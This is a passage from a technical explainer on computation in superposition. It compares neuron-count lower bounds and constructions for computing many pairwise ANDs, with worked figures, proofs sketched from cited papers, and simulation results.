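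The two bounds also make slightly different assumptions. The lower bound requires every task to use the same encoding and readouts, but Adler and Shavit's construction draws random sets for each task and redraws them if they fail. For Neural Permutation, we can remove this difference by doubling the depth. We fix sets that work for more than half of all permutations, then split any permutation into a first reordering and a second that completes it. The sets work for more than half of the possible first reorderings and for more than half of the matching second ones, so for at least one split they work for both.

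In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues still list the same gap between the two bounds. *Circuits in Superposition* uses a different construction, which packs many small networks, each with its own arbitrary task, into one large network that runs only a few of them at a time. The number of small networks that fit is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the large network, so it also grows roughly as the square of the width.

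### Where does the extra logarithm come from?

The construction records each feature's new position very redundantly. Moving one feature adds a connection from every neuron in its old set to every neuron in its new one. With 40 neurons in each set, this adds 1,600 connections, but specifying the position takes only about 18.5 bits. In general, the construction uses on the order of log² m′ weights per output, while the counting argument requires only log m′ bits.

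Sets of about √(log m′) neurons would close the gap, but they are too small to control the noise. For a million features, each set would have about five neurons. With 50,000 neurons in the layer, the average noise would be 0.02, but each accidental overlap would add 0.2, so two overlaps would exceed the ¼ limit. With two features on, about 230 neurons would typically have two or more overlaps. Larger sets would exceed the limit less often because more overlaps would have to fall on the same neuron.

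This noise is proportional to m log² m / n², so Adler and Shavit's construction needs a width n of at least about √m · log m. They describe the noise as precisely the obstruction to using fewer than about √(m log m) neurons, but that lower bound is smaller, and it comes from a counting argument that would hold even without noise.

A procedure that looks up orderings in a numbered list already meets the counting bound, so a stronger bound would have to use some property of neural networks that general procedures lack.

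For Neural Permutation, we can match the lower bound's growth rate if the outputs only have to be readable:

1. Give each feature an input direction and an output direction, both chosen by coin flips as in the storage design.
2. For each feature, make an n × n table by multiplying every entry of its output direction by every entry of its input direction.
3. Add up the m tables and use the result as the weight matrix. This design is called a linear associative memory.

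When a feature is on, its own table produces its output direction and the other tables produce noise. Each of the other tables typically adds about 1/n to an output's reading, because the overlap between two input directions and the overlap between two output directions each contribute a factor of 1/√n. The signs are random, so the total noise is typically about √m/n. To keep every reading on the correct side of ½ for every permitted input, the total must be smaller than ½ by a factor of order √(log m). So O(√(m log m)) neurons are enough for a fixed number of active features.

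With a million features and at most two active at a time, this design needs about 28,000 neurons. Rounding the weights to a few bits each adds little noise. If we fix the directions in advance, the design works for almost all permutations instead of all of them, but a network that handles almost all permutations needs nearly as many bits as one that handles all of them.

But the outputs are too noisy for further computation. In each neuron, the noise is about six times as large as the signal, so a ReLU can't remove it. Only a readout that combines all 28,000 neurons can recover the answer. The design doesn't work for 2-AND either, because 2-AND requires applying a ReLU to fairly clean sums partway through. The known construction thus uses its extra factor of √(log m′) to produce outputs that another layer can use. We don't know whether every network with usable outputs needs this factor.

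### More than two active inputs

The gap widens as v, the number of inputs allowed to be on at once, increases. The tests behind the lower bound have only one or two inputs on, so the bound still holds for larger v but doesn't grow. Adler and Shavit's construction needs O(v · 2^v · log m) copies of the network, and they list this exponential growth as a limitation.

The copies also add a factor of log m′ when v, the number of active inputs, is fixed. Adler and Shavit state the rate O(√m′ · log m′) for any fixed v, but tasks with super-heavy inputs need the copies once three inputs can be active. By the argument in their appendix, the width is then O(√m′ · log² m′).

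The exponential growth is avoidable. It arises because each input goes into half of the copies, so a copy that contains two given active inputs usually contains other active inputs too. If each input instead goes into each copy with probability 2/v, a copy isolates a given pair of active inputs with probability about 0.54/v², and O(v³ log m) copies are enough. The table compares the two methods for a million inputs.

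| Active inputs | Copies with probability ½ | Copies with probability 2/v |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,064 | 1,894 |
| 10 | 130,000 | 18,800 |
| 20 | 251 million | 159,000 |

This construction is still impractical for a million ANDs. With ten active inputs, each copy would need at least 200 neurons, so all the copies together would need almost four million, compared with one million for the naive design.

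As Shi and colleagues describe it, a construction by Hänni and colleagues uses Õ(m′^(2/3) · v²) neurons per layer to imitate a circuit with m′ gates per layer, at most v of which are active at any stage. It works for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, though the published argument is only a proof sketch. Its width grows only as v², which is better than exponential growth when v is large, but its dependence on m′ is worse when v is fixed. With a million outputs, the factor that depends on m′ is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring logarithms.

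The number of neurons must grow somewhat with v. If v inputs are on, ANDs of separate pairs can turn on any v/2 outputs. If each output must also be linearly accessible, Garg and colleagues' storage bound applies to the output layer, which then needs on the order of (v²/log v) · log(m′/v) neurons. Ignoring logarithms, this bound exceeds √m′ only when v reaches about m′^(1/4), or about 32 for a million outputs. For smaller v, the strongest of these lower bounds is still the one proved with at most two active inputs.

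### Outputs in any order

If the outputs may come in any order and the network may make permanent mistakes, the proved minimum is only Ω(m′) bits, or Ω(√m′) neurons at fixed depth and precision. The construction for ordered outputs also works in this case, so the gap between the lower bound and the construction is a factor of log m′ in neurons and log² m′ in bits. For a million ANDs with mistakes on 10 per cent of the tests, the earlier bound of 1.06 million bits requires 257 neurons in each of two 8-bit layers, compared with 1,016 for ordered outputs.

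Without mistakes, the gap shrinks to the one for ordered outputs if the ANDs come from a much larger set of possible pairs.

When mistakes are allowed, the logarithm may be missing because the proof only tests inputs with one active pair. Inputs with more active features could be more informative. For example, an input with ten of 10,000 features on contains 45 active pairs. If the task is a random list of a million ANDs, the list includes 0.9 of those pairs on average, so a network that always outputs zero would fail more than half of these tests. To turn this into a lower bound, one would still have to prove that there are enough lists whose answers differ on many such inputs.

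### Inputs that are not sparse

If any number of inputs can be on, the naive design with m′ neurons works, but the constructions that use superposition do not. Counting parameters still gives a lower bound of only Ω(√(m′ log m′)).

If each activation has a fixed number of bits, most of this gap closes for some tasks. The ANDs of a million separate pairs of inputs can produce any pattern of a million zeros and ones, so a layer with 8-bit activations needs at least 125,000 neurons to represent the outputs.

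This argument doesn't cover activations with very high precision. For a single layer, Adler and Shavit give a different reason to doubt that much compression is possible, and credit it to a personal communication from the complexity theorist Ryan Williams. Computing 2-AND on all inputs with a layer of o(m′/log m′) neurons (a number that grows more slowly than m′/log m′) would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture.

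The conjecture concerns the problem of deciding whether N lists of d zeros and ones include two that are orthogonal, meaning they never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about N²d steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm is substantially faster in general, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, time N^(2−δ) is not enough once d is a sufficiently large multiple of log N.

A narrow 2-AND layer would lead to a much faster algorithm:

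1. Use the two lists as the inputs of a network that computes one AND for each of the d positions. The lists are orthogonal if all d ANDs are 0.
2. Each ReLU is on when a number computed from the first list exceeds a number computed from the second. By sorting these numbers, the algorithm can group the pairs of lists into blocks in which every ReLU stays on or stays off. It doesn't have to examine each pair separately. With n ReLUs, this takes about N · (log N)^n steps, apart from a constant raised to the power n.
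3. Within a block, the number of true ANDs is the sum of two numbers, one depending only on the first list and the other only on the second. The algorithm finds the smallest sum by minimising the two numbers separately. An orthogonal pair exists if the smallest sum in some block is 0.

If d is a fixed multiple of log N and n is o(d/log d), then (log N)^n grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N, so the search would take little more than N steps, provided the algorithm can also find the network's weights quickly. The same method works for any fixed number of layers, because once we specify which ReLUs are on, each comparison in a later layer is again between a number from one list and a number from the other.

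Adler and Shavit note that refuting the conjecture would imply circuit lower bounds that researchers have conjectured for decades. It would also undermine many results about how fast algorithms can be, because those results assume the conjecture.

The constructions for sparse inputs don't conflict with the conjecture. If each list has at most v ones, only about d^v different lists are possible. For fixed v and d proportional to log N, an algorithm can remove the duplicates and quickly compare all the remaining lists.

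## Why do some networks compute all pairwise ANDs with fewer neurons than the bound?

A single layer of about 5,400 neurons can make all 499,999,500,000 pairwise ANDs of a million inputs readable, if at most two inputs are on. A network with two layers and 8-bit parameters needs at least 1.08 million neurons per layer to compute that many ANDs in any prescribed order. These figures are consistent because the small layer is the same for every order, and the readouts that put its answers in order are not part of it.

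### The random-subset construction

The universal AND has m′ = m(m−1)/2 outputs, one for each pair of inputs. In the simplest design by Hänni and colleagues, each input has its own coordinate and only the neurons are in superposition. The design uses the input channels described earlier, so each neuron has a weight of 1 from a random subset of the inputs and a bias of −1. Its activation is one less than the number of inputs in its subset that are on, or 0 if none are on.

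To read x ∧ y, we average the activations of all the neurons whose subsets contain both x and y. If each subset includes each input with probability p, there are about p²n of these shared neurons. With at most v inputs on, the reading depends on x and y as follows:

- If both are on, every shared neuron has an activation of at least 1. The average exceeds 1 by about (v−2)p, because some subsets contain other active inputs too.
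- If only x is on, a shared neuron stays at 0 unless its subset contains another active input. The reading is at most about (v−1)p instead of 0.
- If neither is on, a shared neuron needs two other active inputs in its subset, so the reading is only about v²p²/2.

A small p therefore keeps the errors small, but if p is too small, some pairs share no neurons. Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√n, so each pair shares about log⁴m neurons and the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For fixed v and a permitted error of ε, they prove that O(log⁸m/ε²) neurons are enough. This grows more slowly than any positive power of m, and therefore more slowly than √m′, which grows in proportion to m.

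Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸m is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the formula is no guide to practical sizes. But the design itself does much better than the formula. Suppose at most two inputs are on and each reading only has to fall on the correct side of ½. The main danger is that a third input connects to at least half of the neurons that some pair shares. For a given pair and a given third input, the chance of this is at most

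[1 − p²(1 − 2√(p(1−p)))]ⁿ.

There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ such combinations. With p = 0.24, a layer of 5,400 neurons has at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the problem in all of them. Each neuron then connects to about 240,000 inputs, and each pair of inputs shares about 311 neurons.

### Random weights also work

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with no biases and weights drawn at random from a normal distribution also makes every pairwise AND readable. The layer's width again only has to grow as a power of log m.

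The readout for x ∧ y adds the activations of the neurons whose weights from x and y have the same sign, subtracts the activations of the others, and rescales the result. If either input is off, its weights don't affect the activations, so their signs divide the neurons into two random groups with nearly equal totals. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel, so the values before the ReLU vary more widely among the same-sign neurons. Because the ReLU keeps only positive values, the same-sign group then has the larger total.

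This also works if the inputs are in superposition along nearly perpendicular directions. A random n × n matrix followed by a ReLU makes all the ANDs readable for any number of inputs up to a fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. The proof requires the input activation vector to have about the same length whichever features are on. If the number of active features varies, Hänni and colleagues use two extra layers to equalise the lengths by adding a suitable multiple of one random direction.

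### One fixed task needs no description

A random network's weights are set before anyone chooses a pair, so they can't contain information about which ANDs someone wants or where each answer should go. The lower bound doesn't require the weights to contain this information, because the bound is 0 bits for a single fixed task.

Suppose Alice tries to use the 5,400-neuron layer to send Bob a message encoded as an ordering of the ANDs. The layer's weights are the same for every ordering, so Bob can't learn the ordering from them. Alice also has to tell him which pair's readout belongs to each output position. This takes about 37.4 bits per output, or 18.7 trillion bits in total, which is exactly the amount the counting theorem requires.

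Hänni and colleagues don't count this information in the size of the network. They formally define a solution as an encoding matrix, a network and a readout matrix, and count only the network's neurons towards the width. Li and colleagues leave out the readouts too. For a million inputs, the readout matrix has 5,400 entries for each of the 500 billion outputs, or 2.7 quadrillion in total. The counting theorem also allows an enormous readout, but only if it is the same for every task.

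A large family of tasks can share one layer if the readouts can change. A neuron with a bias of −(k−1) responds only when at least k inputs in its subset are on, so the random-subset design extends to ANDs of k inputs. Since every Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs, a readout can combine these into any function of a few inputs. Hänni and colleagues use this to make all the outputs of a shallow circuit readable from a single layer. We can switch to another circuit of the same depth by changing only the readouts.

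### Writing the answers into the next layer

The bound applies again when the network has to pass chosen ANDs to a later layer that reads them in a fixed code. Let c_k be the fixed direction for output k in that code, and let r_k be the readout for the k-th pair on the list. We can build the weight matrix between the two layers like the linear associative memory described earlier, with r_k as the input direction and c_k as the output direction.

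Reordering the list changes which readout goes with which direction, so each of the m′! orders needs a different matrix. The matrix must therefore again hold about m′ log m′ bits. If both layers have n neurons and each weight has a fixed number of bits, this gives the same bound, n = Ω(√(m′ log m′)).

For the 500 billion ANDs in the example, if the first layer kept its 5,400 neurons and fixed weights, the next layer would need at least 433 million neurons with 8-bit weights. If the two layers had the same width, each would need at least 1.53 million.

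A network can avoid this matrix if its later neurons read the ANDs they need directly from the first layer. The weights of those later neurons then encode which pairs to use, so this information still takes up parameters. The saving is real only if the network always uses the same ANDs in the same way, or if something outside the network selects them.

### Two explanations of the conflict

Adler and Shavit note that the all-pairs algorithm in the January 2024 notes by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni uses fewer neurons than their own lower bound. They say this is possible because the algorithm puts only the neurons in superposition and gives each input and output its own place.

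This makes sense if we count the readouts as part of the network. As with separate inputs, the matrix for m′ separate outputs has n·m′ weights, which is more than enough to encode the order even when n is very small.

The saving remains even when the inputs are in superposition. In another theorem, Hänni and colleagues show that a square layer with Õ(√m) neurons is then enough, for fixed v and ε. That is about m′^(1/4), still far below √m′. The outputs are also in superposition, since the layer's activations carry all of them at once.

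Shi and colleagues explain that the lower bound applies to a design that can carry out any task in a family, while the universal AND is one fixed task. They also say that a fair comparison must count the resources used for encoding and readout. They reject the idea that the saving comes from accepting approximate answers, because a threshold of ½ turns any reading with an error below ½ into an exact answer.

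The superposed inputs matter little, as we can see by choosing the encoding ourselves, which the theorem allows. We can reuse the random subsets from the first design and give each input a direction with a 1 for each neuron whose subset contains that input and a 0 for the others. Each activation in the encoded input is then the number of active inputs in one subset. The network can use the identity matrix as its weights, and each neuron then copies one activation, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU.

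This gives the same activations as the first design, so 5,400 neurons are again enough for a million inputs. The inputs are properly stored, since averaging an input's neurons and applying a threshold of ¾ recovers its value. But an identity matrix can't specify an arbitrary list of ANDs. The encoder mixes the inputs, the ReLUs compute the ANDs, and the readouts determine which output gives each AND.

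Shi and colleagues' explanation is therefore more general. Adler and Shavit's remark about separate outputs still explains where the missing bits can go when the task varies.

### Is it m^(2/3) or √m?

In their abstract, Hänni and colleagues give a width of Õ(m^(2/3)) for the universal AND with superposed inputs, but their theorem gives Õ(√m). For a million inputs, these widths are about 10,000 and 1,000 neurons, ignoring logarithms. Both are upper bounds, so they are consistent, and the theorem's is stronger. In terms of the number of outputs, m′, they are about m′^(1/3) and m′^(1/4), so either would be below the bound for ordered lists.

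The larger exponent arises if the network first unpacks inputs stored along ordinary nearly perpendicular directions and then feeds them into random subsets. We can estimate the noise for fixed v, again ignoring logarithms:

1. Each unpacked input has an error of about 1/√n.
2. Each neuron's subset contains about m/√n inputs, so the neuron adds up that many errors.
3. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √(m/√n) × 1/√n, which equals √m / n^(3/4).

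This sum is small only if n is larger than about m^(2/3). The sketched proof of the √m theorem uses the same unpacking step, and its explanation for the smaller width is careful tracking of the errors, but this estimate doesn't support that. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because the design with the identity matrix needs only a power of log m neurons, and the random network needs fewer than √m if m grows as, say, n³.

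### From one layer to deep circuits

Hänni and colleagues need a width of Õ(m′^(2/3)) to imitate deep circuits for fixed v. The exponent is again 2/3, but here it applies to the number of gates per layer, m′. This width is above the lower bound, as it must be, because an arbitrary circuit can have any gates in any order and each layer has to pass its results to the next, so the weights must specify the circuit. A layer of this width has about m′^(4/3) weights, enough to store m′ log m′ bits when m′ is large.

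With n neurons, a network can imitate a circuit with about n^1.5 gates per layer, while Adler and Shavit's construction for 2-AND can compute nearly n² outputs.

Hänni and colleagues follow each AND layer with a correction layer. This layer assigns each feature a random set of about √n neurons, adds the feature's reading to each of them with a random sign, and rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding removes the noise if it is below ⅓ in every neuron. Each neuron adds up about m′/√n readings with errors of about 1/√n, as in the earlier estimate, so the noise stays small enough for up to about n^1.5 features.

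*Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery in Computation in Superposition* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) attributes the difference to what each method preserves from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues' method keeps every linear reading within about 1/√n of the correct value. When there are many more features than neurons, no correction layer can make all these errors much smaller, because the inequality used earlier for storage shows that the squared interference between two features averages at least about 1/n.

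Adler and Shavit's networks only need to keep the values of active and inactive features far enough apart for a threshold to distinguish them. Suppose 1,000 neurons store a million features, of which an average of five are active at a time. Borobia and colleagues calculate that a linear reading then has a root-mean-square error of at least about 0.07. An error of that size is well within what a threshold of ½ can handle. They also prove that, for random directions and a random set of active features, thresholds can recover n² features when up to about n/log n of them are active.

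They conclude that at n^1.5, the errors from one AND layer just fit within the tolerance of this particular correction layer. n^1.5 isn't a limit on every design that uses approximate linear readings.

Thresholds can't be the whole explanation, however, because Hänni and colleagues' correction layer also rounds its neurons. The number of neurons that each feature uses matters too. If each feature uses S neurons, a neuron adds up about m′S/n readings. With random signs and typical errors of 1/√n, the noise is about √(m′S)/n. Setting S to √n allows about n^1.5 features, while setting S to log m′ allows nearly n². (Adler and Shavit don't use random signs, so their noise doesn't cancel, which costs them another factor of about log m′.)

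Small sets produce rarer but larger errors. In the earlier example with 100,000 neurons and 40 per feature, most inactive features have no error when one other feature is on, but some have an error of 1/40. The root-mean-square error is 1/√n, or about 0.003, the same as with the larger sets. In their proof, Hänni and colleagues track only the largest error that any reading might have. If every reading could be off by 1/40, their correction layer would seem to need far more neurons. Adler and Shavit instead count the overlaps, so they can use the fact that most readings have no error.

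Deciding which method is better at realistic widths requires the constants and logarithmic factors of both, not just the exponents. Borobia and colleagues calculate that n² is 30 to 60 times n^1.5 for widths of about 1,000 to 4,000. But Adler and Shavit's construction only guarantees on the order of n²/(log n)² outputs, and (log₂ n)² is about 143 at a width of 4,000. The result of Hänni and colleagues also omits logarithmic factors.

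The table compares the results for small fixed errors ε. In the first three rows, the task is fixed and m′ = m(m−1)/2.

| Task | Source | Readout | Inputs on | Layers | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, separate inputs | Hänni and colleagues | One weighted sum per AND, outside the network | Up to a fixed v | 1 | O(log⁸m) |
| All pairs, superposed inputs, encoding chosen by the builder | Hänni and colleagues | One weighted sum per AND, outside the network | Up to a fixed v | 1 | Õ(√m), about m′^(1/4) |
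| All pairs, superposed inputs, random weights | Hänni and colleagues | One weighted sum per AND, outside the network | Up to a fixed v | 1, or 3 if the number of active inputs varies | Any fixed positive power of m |
| Any circuit with m′ gates per layer | Hänni and colleagues | Small linear errors, with corrections between stages | At most v features on at every stage | 2 per circuit layer | Õ(m′^(2/3) · v²) |
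| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs, construction | Adler and Shavit | Exact zeros and ones after thresholds | Up to 2 | A fixed number | O(√m′ · log m′) |
| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs, lower bound | Adler and Shavit | Any readout that is the same for every task | 2 in the tests | A fixed number, with a fixed number of bits per parameter | Ω(√(m′ log m′)) |

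## How wide must a layer be if every output has its own readout?

If every output has its own threshold unit, a layer needs roughly 3,200 to 5,400 numbers to support all 499,999,500,000 pairwise ANDs of a million features, 20 of which are on at once. The figure depends on where the units put their thresholds and how strictly we rule out errors. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li and colleagues find both the growth rates of these widths and their constants.

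### Reading an AND from the stored vector

Li and colleagues use a layer that only stores the features. Each AND has its own unit, which takes a weighted sum of the stored vector and compares it with a threshold, so no shared neurons compute the ANDs. They count the n numbers in the vector but not these units.

Each feature gets a direction made of n independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, so the direction's length is close to 1. Exactly v of the m features, chosen at random, are on, and the stored vector is the sum of their directions. Reading along a feature's direction gives about 1 if the feature is on and about 0 if it is off, plus a random error from interference with typical size s = √(v/n).

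The unit for x ∧ y uses the sum of the two features' directions as its weights, so it adds their two readings. Without interference the total would be 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 1.5. With a million features, 20 of them on, the ANDs divide as follows.

| Features of the AND that are on | Number of ANDs | Total without interference | Error that gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 499,979,500,210 | 0 | Above 1.5 |
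| One | 19,999,600 | 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Both | 190 | 2 | −0.5 or below |

Nearly all the risk of failure comes from the ANDs with one feature on. At n = 4,748, the typical error in a total is 0.092, and these ANDs fail when the error reaches 5.4 times that. The ANDs with neither feature on are 25,000 times as numerous, but they fail only when the error reaches 16 times the typical error, which practically never happens.

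### Expected errors and flawless draws

Li and colleagues compare two requirements as v and m/v grow. The first is that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero, and the second is that the chance of getting every output right goes to one. They find a critical width for each. A layer that is wider than this by any fixed percentage meets the requirement in the limit. If the layer is narrower by any fixed percentage, the expected number of errors grows without bound in the first case, and the chance of getting every output right goes to zero in the second.

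Requiring a low expected number of errors is stricter than requiring a low chance of any error. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the expected number of errors, but the expected number can be large even when errors are rare. Suppose each draw picks new directions and a new active set, and a layer makes a million errors on one draw in 1,000 and none on the others. It averages 1,000 errors per draw, yet makes no errors on 99.9 per cent of draws.

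ANDs that share a feature can fail together. At n = 5,380, an active feature's reading is too high by 0.25 or more in about one draw in 2,400. That uses up half the margin of every AND that pairs this feature with an inactive one. About 21 of the million inactive features usually also have readings above 0.25, so about 21 ANDs fail at once.

### The disc and the rectangle

We can find both critical widths by plotting a point for every AND with exactly one feature on. The point's horizontal coordinate is the error in the active feature's reading, and its vertical coordinate is the error in the inactive feature's reading, both in units of s. The AND fails if the two coordinates add up to more than 0.5/s, which puts the point beyond a diagonal line. Widening the layer makes s smaller and moves the line outwards, so we need to find how far out the line must be to clear the points.

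The largest of N independent errors, in these units, is close to √(2 ln N) when N is large. Write

a = √(2 ln v) and b = √(2 ln(m − v)),

so that a is about the largest error among the active features and b the largest among the inactive ones. In the example, a = 2.45 and b = 5.26.

**Expected errors.** To get an expected number of errors, we add up each AND's own chance of failing. It makes no difference to the sum whether the ANDs fail together, so we may treat all v(m − v) points as independent. A cloud of that many independent points roughly fills a disc of radius √(2 ln(v(m − v))), which equals √(a² + b²), or 5.80. The largest sum of coordinates on the disc is √2 times the radius, or 8.20. Setting this equal to 0.5/s gives

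n = 8v(a² + b²) = 5,380.

**All outputs right.** The real points form a grid, because there are only v different horizontal positions and m − v vertical ones. The grid fills a rectangle that reaches a distance a to either side and b up and down. The task includes every pair, so some AND combines the largest active error with the largest inactive one. Its point is at the corner, where the coordinates add up to a + b = 7.70, and

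n = 4v(a + b)² = 4,748.

The corners of the rectangle lie on the edge of the disc. But as the line moves inwards, it first touches the disc at (4.10, 4.10), far to the right of the rectangle. A point can be there only if one of just 20 active features has an error of 4.10, which happens in one draw in 2,400, as described above. Those rare draws raise the expected number of errors without affecting a typical draw. For ANDs of more than two features, the disc becomes a ball and the rectangle becomes a box.

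The gap between the two widths comes entirely from shared features. If no two ANDs share a feature, and there are enough ANDs, both demands require the same width. Li and colleagues also look at an intermediate case, in which each active feature has a private set of inactive partners. Sharing then lowers the width only when each active feature has more partners than there are active features.

The formulas assume that v is large, so they are only a guide when v = 20. Li and colleagues also give an exact formula for the error rate of a single unit, which implies 1.1 expected errors per draw at n = 4,748. A rough calculation suggests that only about 8 per cent of draws contain any error, so those that do have more than ten wrong outputs on average.

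### Moving the threshold

A threshold of 1.5 leaves equal room for errors in both directions, but the largest upward error is bigger than the largest downward one. Among the ANDs with one feature on, the largest upward error is about a + b = 7.70. Among the 190 ANDs with both features on, the largest downward error is about 2a = 4.90, because it comes from the two lowest of 20 readings. The threshold should therefore be higher than 1.5.

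The totals 1 and 2 differ by 1, and both errors must fit in that gap, so s(a + b + 2a) = 1. This gives n = v(3a + b)², or 3,175, and puts the threshold at 1 + 7.70/12.60 = 1.61. For the expected number of errors, replacing a + b with the disc's 8.20 gives n = 3,430 and a threshold of 1.63.

At a given width, this small shift greatly changes the expected number of errors. With n = 3,175, the exact formula gives about 140 for a threshold of 1.5 and about 1.2 for 1.61.

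| Demand | Threshold | Critical width | Limit when ln v is negligible beside ln m | Width for m = 1 million, v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors vanish | 1.5 | 8v(a² + b²) | 16 v ln m | 5,380 |
| All outputs right | 1.5 | 4v(a + b)² | 8 v ln m | 4,748 |
| Expected errors vanish | Optimised | 2v(√2·a + √(a² + b²))² | 4 v ln m | 3,430 |
| All outputs right | Optimised | v(3a + b)² | 2 v ln m | 3,175 |

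In the limit, optimising the threshold divides the width by four, and accepting rare bad draws halves it again. All four widths still grow as v ln m, the rate that Vompa found sufficient for reading the stored features themselves.

The limits of 16, 8, 4 and 2 are poor estimates at realistic sizes. For a million features with 20 active, they give widths of 4,421, 2,210, 1,105 and 553, and the last is less than a fifth of the 3,175 from the full formula. This happens because a/b is about √(ln v / ln m), which shrinks very slowly as m grows. With 20 active features, the full formula comes within 10 per cent of 2 v ln m only when m has about 4,900 digits. In the example, optimising the threshold divides the width by about 1.5 instead of four, and accepting rare bad draws reduces it by 12 per cent at a threshold of 1.5 and 7 per cent at the optimised one. At the opposite extreme, where ln m is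 close to ln v, all four widths approach 32 v ln v.

The factor v in each formula covers every active feature in the vector, including features that no AND reads. If 60 unrelated features with random directions are active alongside the 20, all four widths quadruple. a and b stay the same because they depend only on the features that the ANDs read.

### Half a trillion ANDs

For the same m′, √(m′ ln m′) is about 3.7 million. The earlier minimum of 1.08 million neurons in each of two 8-bit layers is lower, but still more than 300 times the 3,175 numbers here. As with the universal AND, the results don't conflict, because the information that Adler and Shavit count is in the readouts, which the figure of 3,175 excludes.

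The 5,400 neurons in the earlier universal AND design are close to the 5,380 here only by coincidence. Those neurons compute the ANDs when at most two inputs are active, whereas the vector here does no computation.

Whether it is reasonable to leave out the units depends on what they represent. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trains small networks on the universal AND and treats the readout as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers that use a large share of the ANDs.

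If a later layer has to read the answers from a vector, that vector must also be wide enough. With 20 features on, 190 ANDs are true. Suppose each of the half-trillion outputs gets a random direction, and the new vector is the sum of the directions of the true ones. Li and colleagues' formula for reading these outputs, with an optimised threshold and a vanishing expected number of errors, gives a width of about 21,300. This is six times the width for the inputs, even though each unit now reads only one feature. The number of true ANDs grows as v²/2, so the output vector soon accounts for most of the width needed.

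### Simulations with a trillion features

Li and colleagues tested the formulas with v = 1,024 active features out of m = v⁴, or about 1.1 trillion. That is too many directions to store, but the simulation doesn't need them. Given the length of the stored vector, the inactive readings are independent and normally distributed, and the active ones follow a similar simple rule. Whether every AND is right depends only on the extreme readings, so for each draw the program samples the 1,024 active readings and the two highest and two lowest inactive ones. At a size small enough for a full simulation (v = 8, m = 40 and n = 100), 12,000 draws with each method gave nearly the same distributions of extreme readings.

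The main runs used 4,096 draws at each width. At n = 369,072, the number of draws with every output right depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Flawless draws out of 4,096 |
|---|---|
| Set for all outputs right | 3,984 |
| Set for the fewest expected errors | 3,912 |
| 1.5 | 2 |

The change from failure to success is gradual at this size. A version of the formula corrected for finite size puts the centre of the transition at n = 273,387, where 15.5 per cent of draws were flawless, against a predicted 15.4 per cent. The theory predicts that 99 per cent of draws will be flawless at about 421,000 numbers with the better threshold and about 569,000 with a threshold of 1.5. In similar runs for ANDs of three features, ORs of two and majorities of three, at most 3.8 per cent of draws were flawless at 0.9 times the predicted width, and at least 82.7 per cent were flawless at 1.2 times.

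Average accuracy is almost useless here. At n = 273,387, about 85 per cent of draws contained a wrong output, yet the expected share of wrong outputs was 7 × 10⁻²². Li and colleagues prove that this share goes to zero whenever n/v grows without limit, however many features there are.

To separate the two demands more clearly, they kept the threshold at 1.5 and raised m as far as v⁶⁴, a number with 193 digits. At 1.5 times the corrected critical width for getting all outputs right, none of the 4,096 simulated draws had any errors. But the exact formula gives 2.8 × 10¹⁹ expected errors, all from draws too rare to show up in the sample. Sampling also underestimates the expected number of errors at m = v⁴, though by much less. With the better threshold and n = 369,072, the simulated draws averaged 0.063 errors, with a standard error of 0.011, while the true expected number is 0.327.

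These runs use directions drawn from the same normal distribution as in the theorems, so they show how well the limiting formulas work at finite sizes, but not whether trained directions behave the same way.

### Could cleverer readouts use a narrower vector?

Li and colleagues prove that, for expected errors, 2v(√2·a + √(a² + b²))² is the smallest first-order width possible with any local readout. A local readout may use any rule to set its weights and threshold from the directions of its own two features, and different ANDs may use different rules. For example, a unit may correct for the exact lengths of its two directions and the overlap between them, but this doesn't lower the critical width.

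The proof that v(3a + b)² is the best possible width for getting all outputs right covers only readouts in which all units share one threshold and combine their two directions with the same pair of coefficients. It holds even if someone picks these shared values after seeing all the readings. Li and colleagues leave open whether units that each have their own rule could manage with a narrower vector. The argument for expected errors doesn't settle this, because it adds up the units' separate chances of failing, and that total can be large even when almost every draw has no errors.

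Both proofs assume random directions and one threshold unit per AND, reading the vector directly. Other designs can do with less:

- A first set of units can recover each feature separately, and a second set can then compute the ANDs from the recovered zeros and ones. Recovery needs a width of only v(a + b)², or 1,187 in the example. Its threshold has to allow for one extreme active reading, whereas reading an AND directly has to allow for three.
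- A code that isn't a sum of directions can use just 2v numbers, or 40 in the example. Number the features from 1 to m, and let p(y) be the product of (y − l)² over all active features l. The code consists of the coefficients of p, apart from the leading 1. For any feature i, p(i) is 0 if i is on and at least 1 if it is off, so i and j are both on exactly when p(i) + p(j) is below ½. Since p(i) is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, one threshold unit per AND is enough. The coefficients are enormous, however: with a million features, one of them can have about 240 digits.

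The widths also depend on the active set being random. If an adversary can choose it after seeing the directions, units with a threshold of 1.5 need a width on the order of v² log m when ln v is small compared with ln m. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar difference between random and worst-case active sets when the task is only to recover the stored features.

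Li and colleagues don't know how far the results extend to other codes. If the entries of the directions are coin flips instead of normally distributed numbers, a width slightly above 16v ln(vm) still makes the expected number of errors go to zero at a threshold of 1.5. The rectangle argument relies on a property of normal distributions, so the width for getting all outputs right is unproved for coin flips and for correlated or learned directions. They also don't know whether a linear code designed for the inputs it will receive could reduce the width from v log m towards v without using enormous numbers. For several layers in a row, they have only a sufficient width, which they get by adding up the error probabilities of all the units. A sharper result would require working out how shared errors in one layer affect the next.

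## What does the bound say about trained networks?

The bound limits what an architecture can learn to compute, but it doesn't give a minimum size for any one trained network. Training selects a single function, for which the counting argument gives a bound of 0 bits. Adler and Shavit point out that their theorem gives no bound for any particular function in the family.

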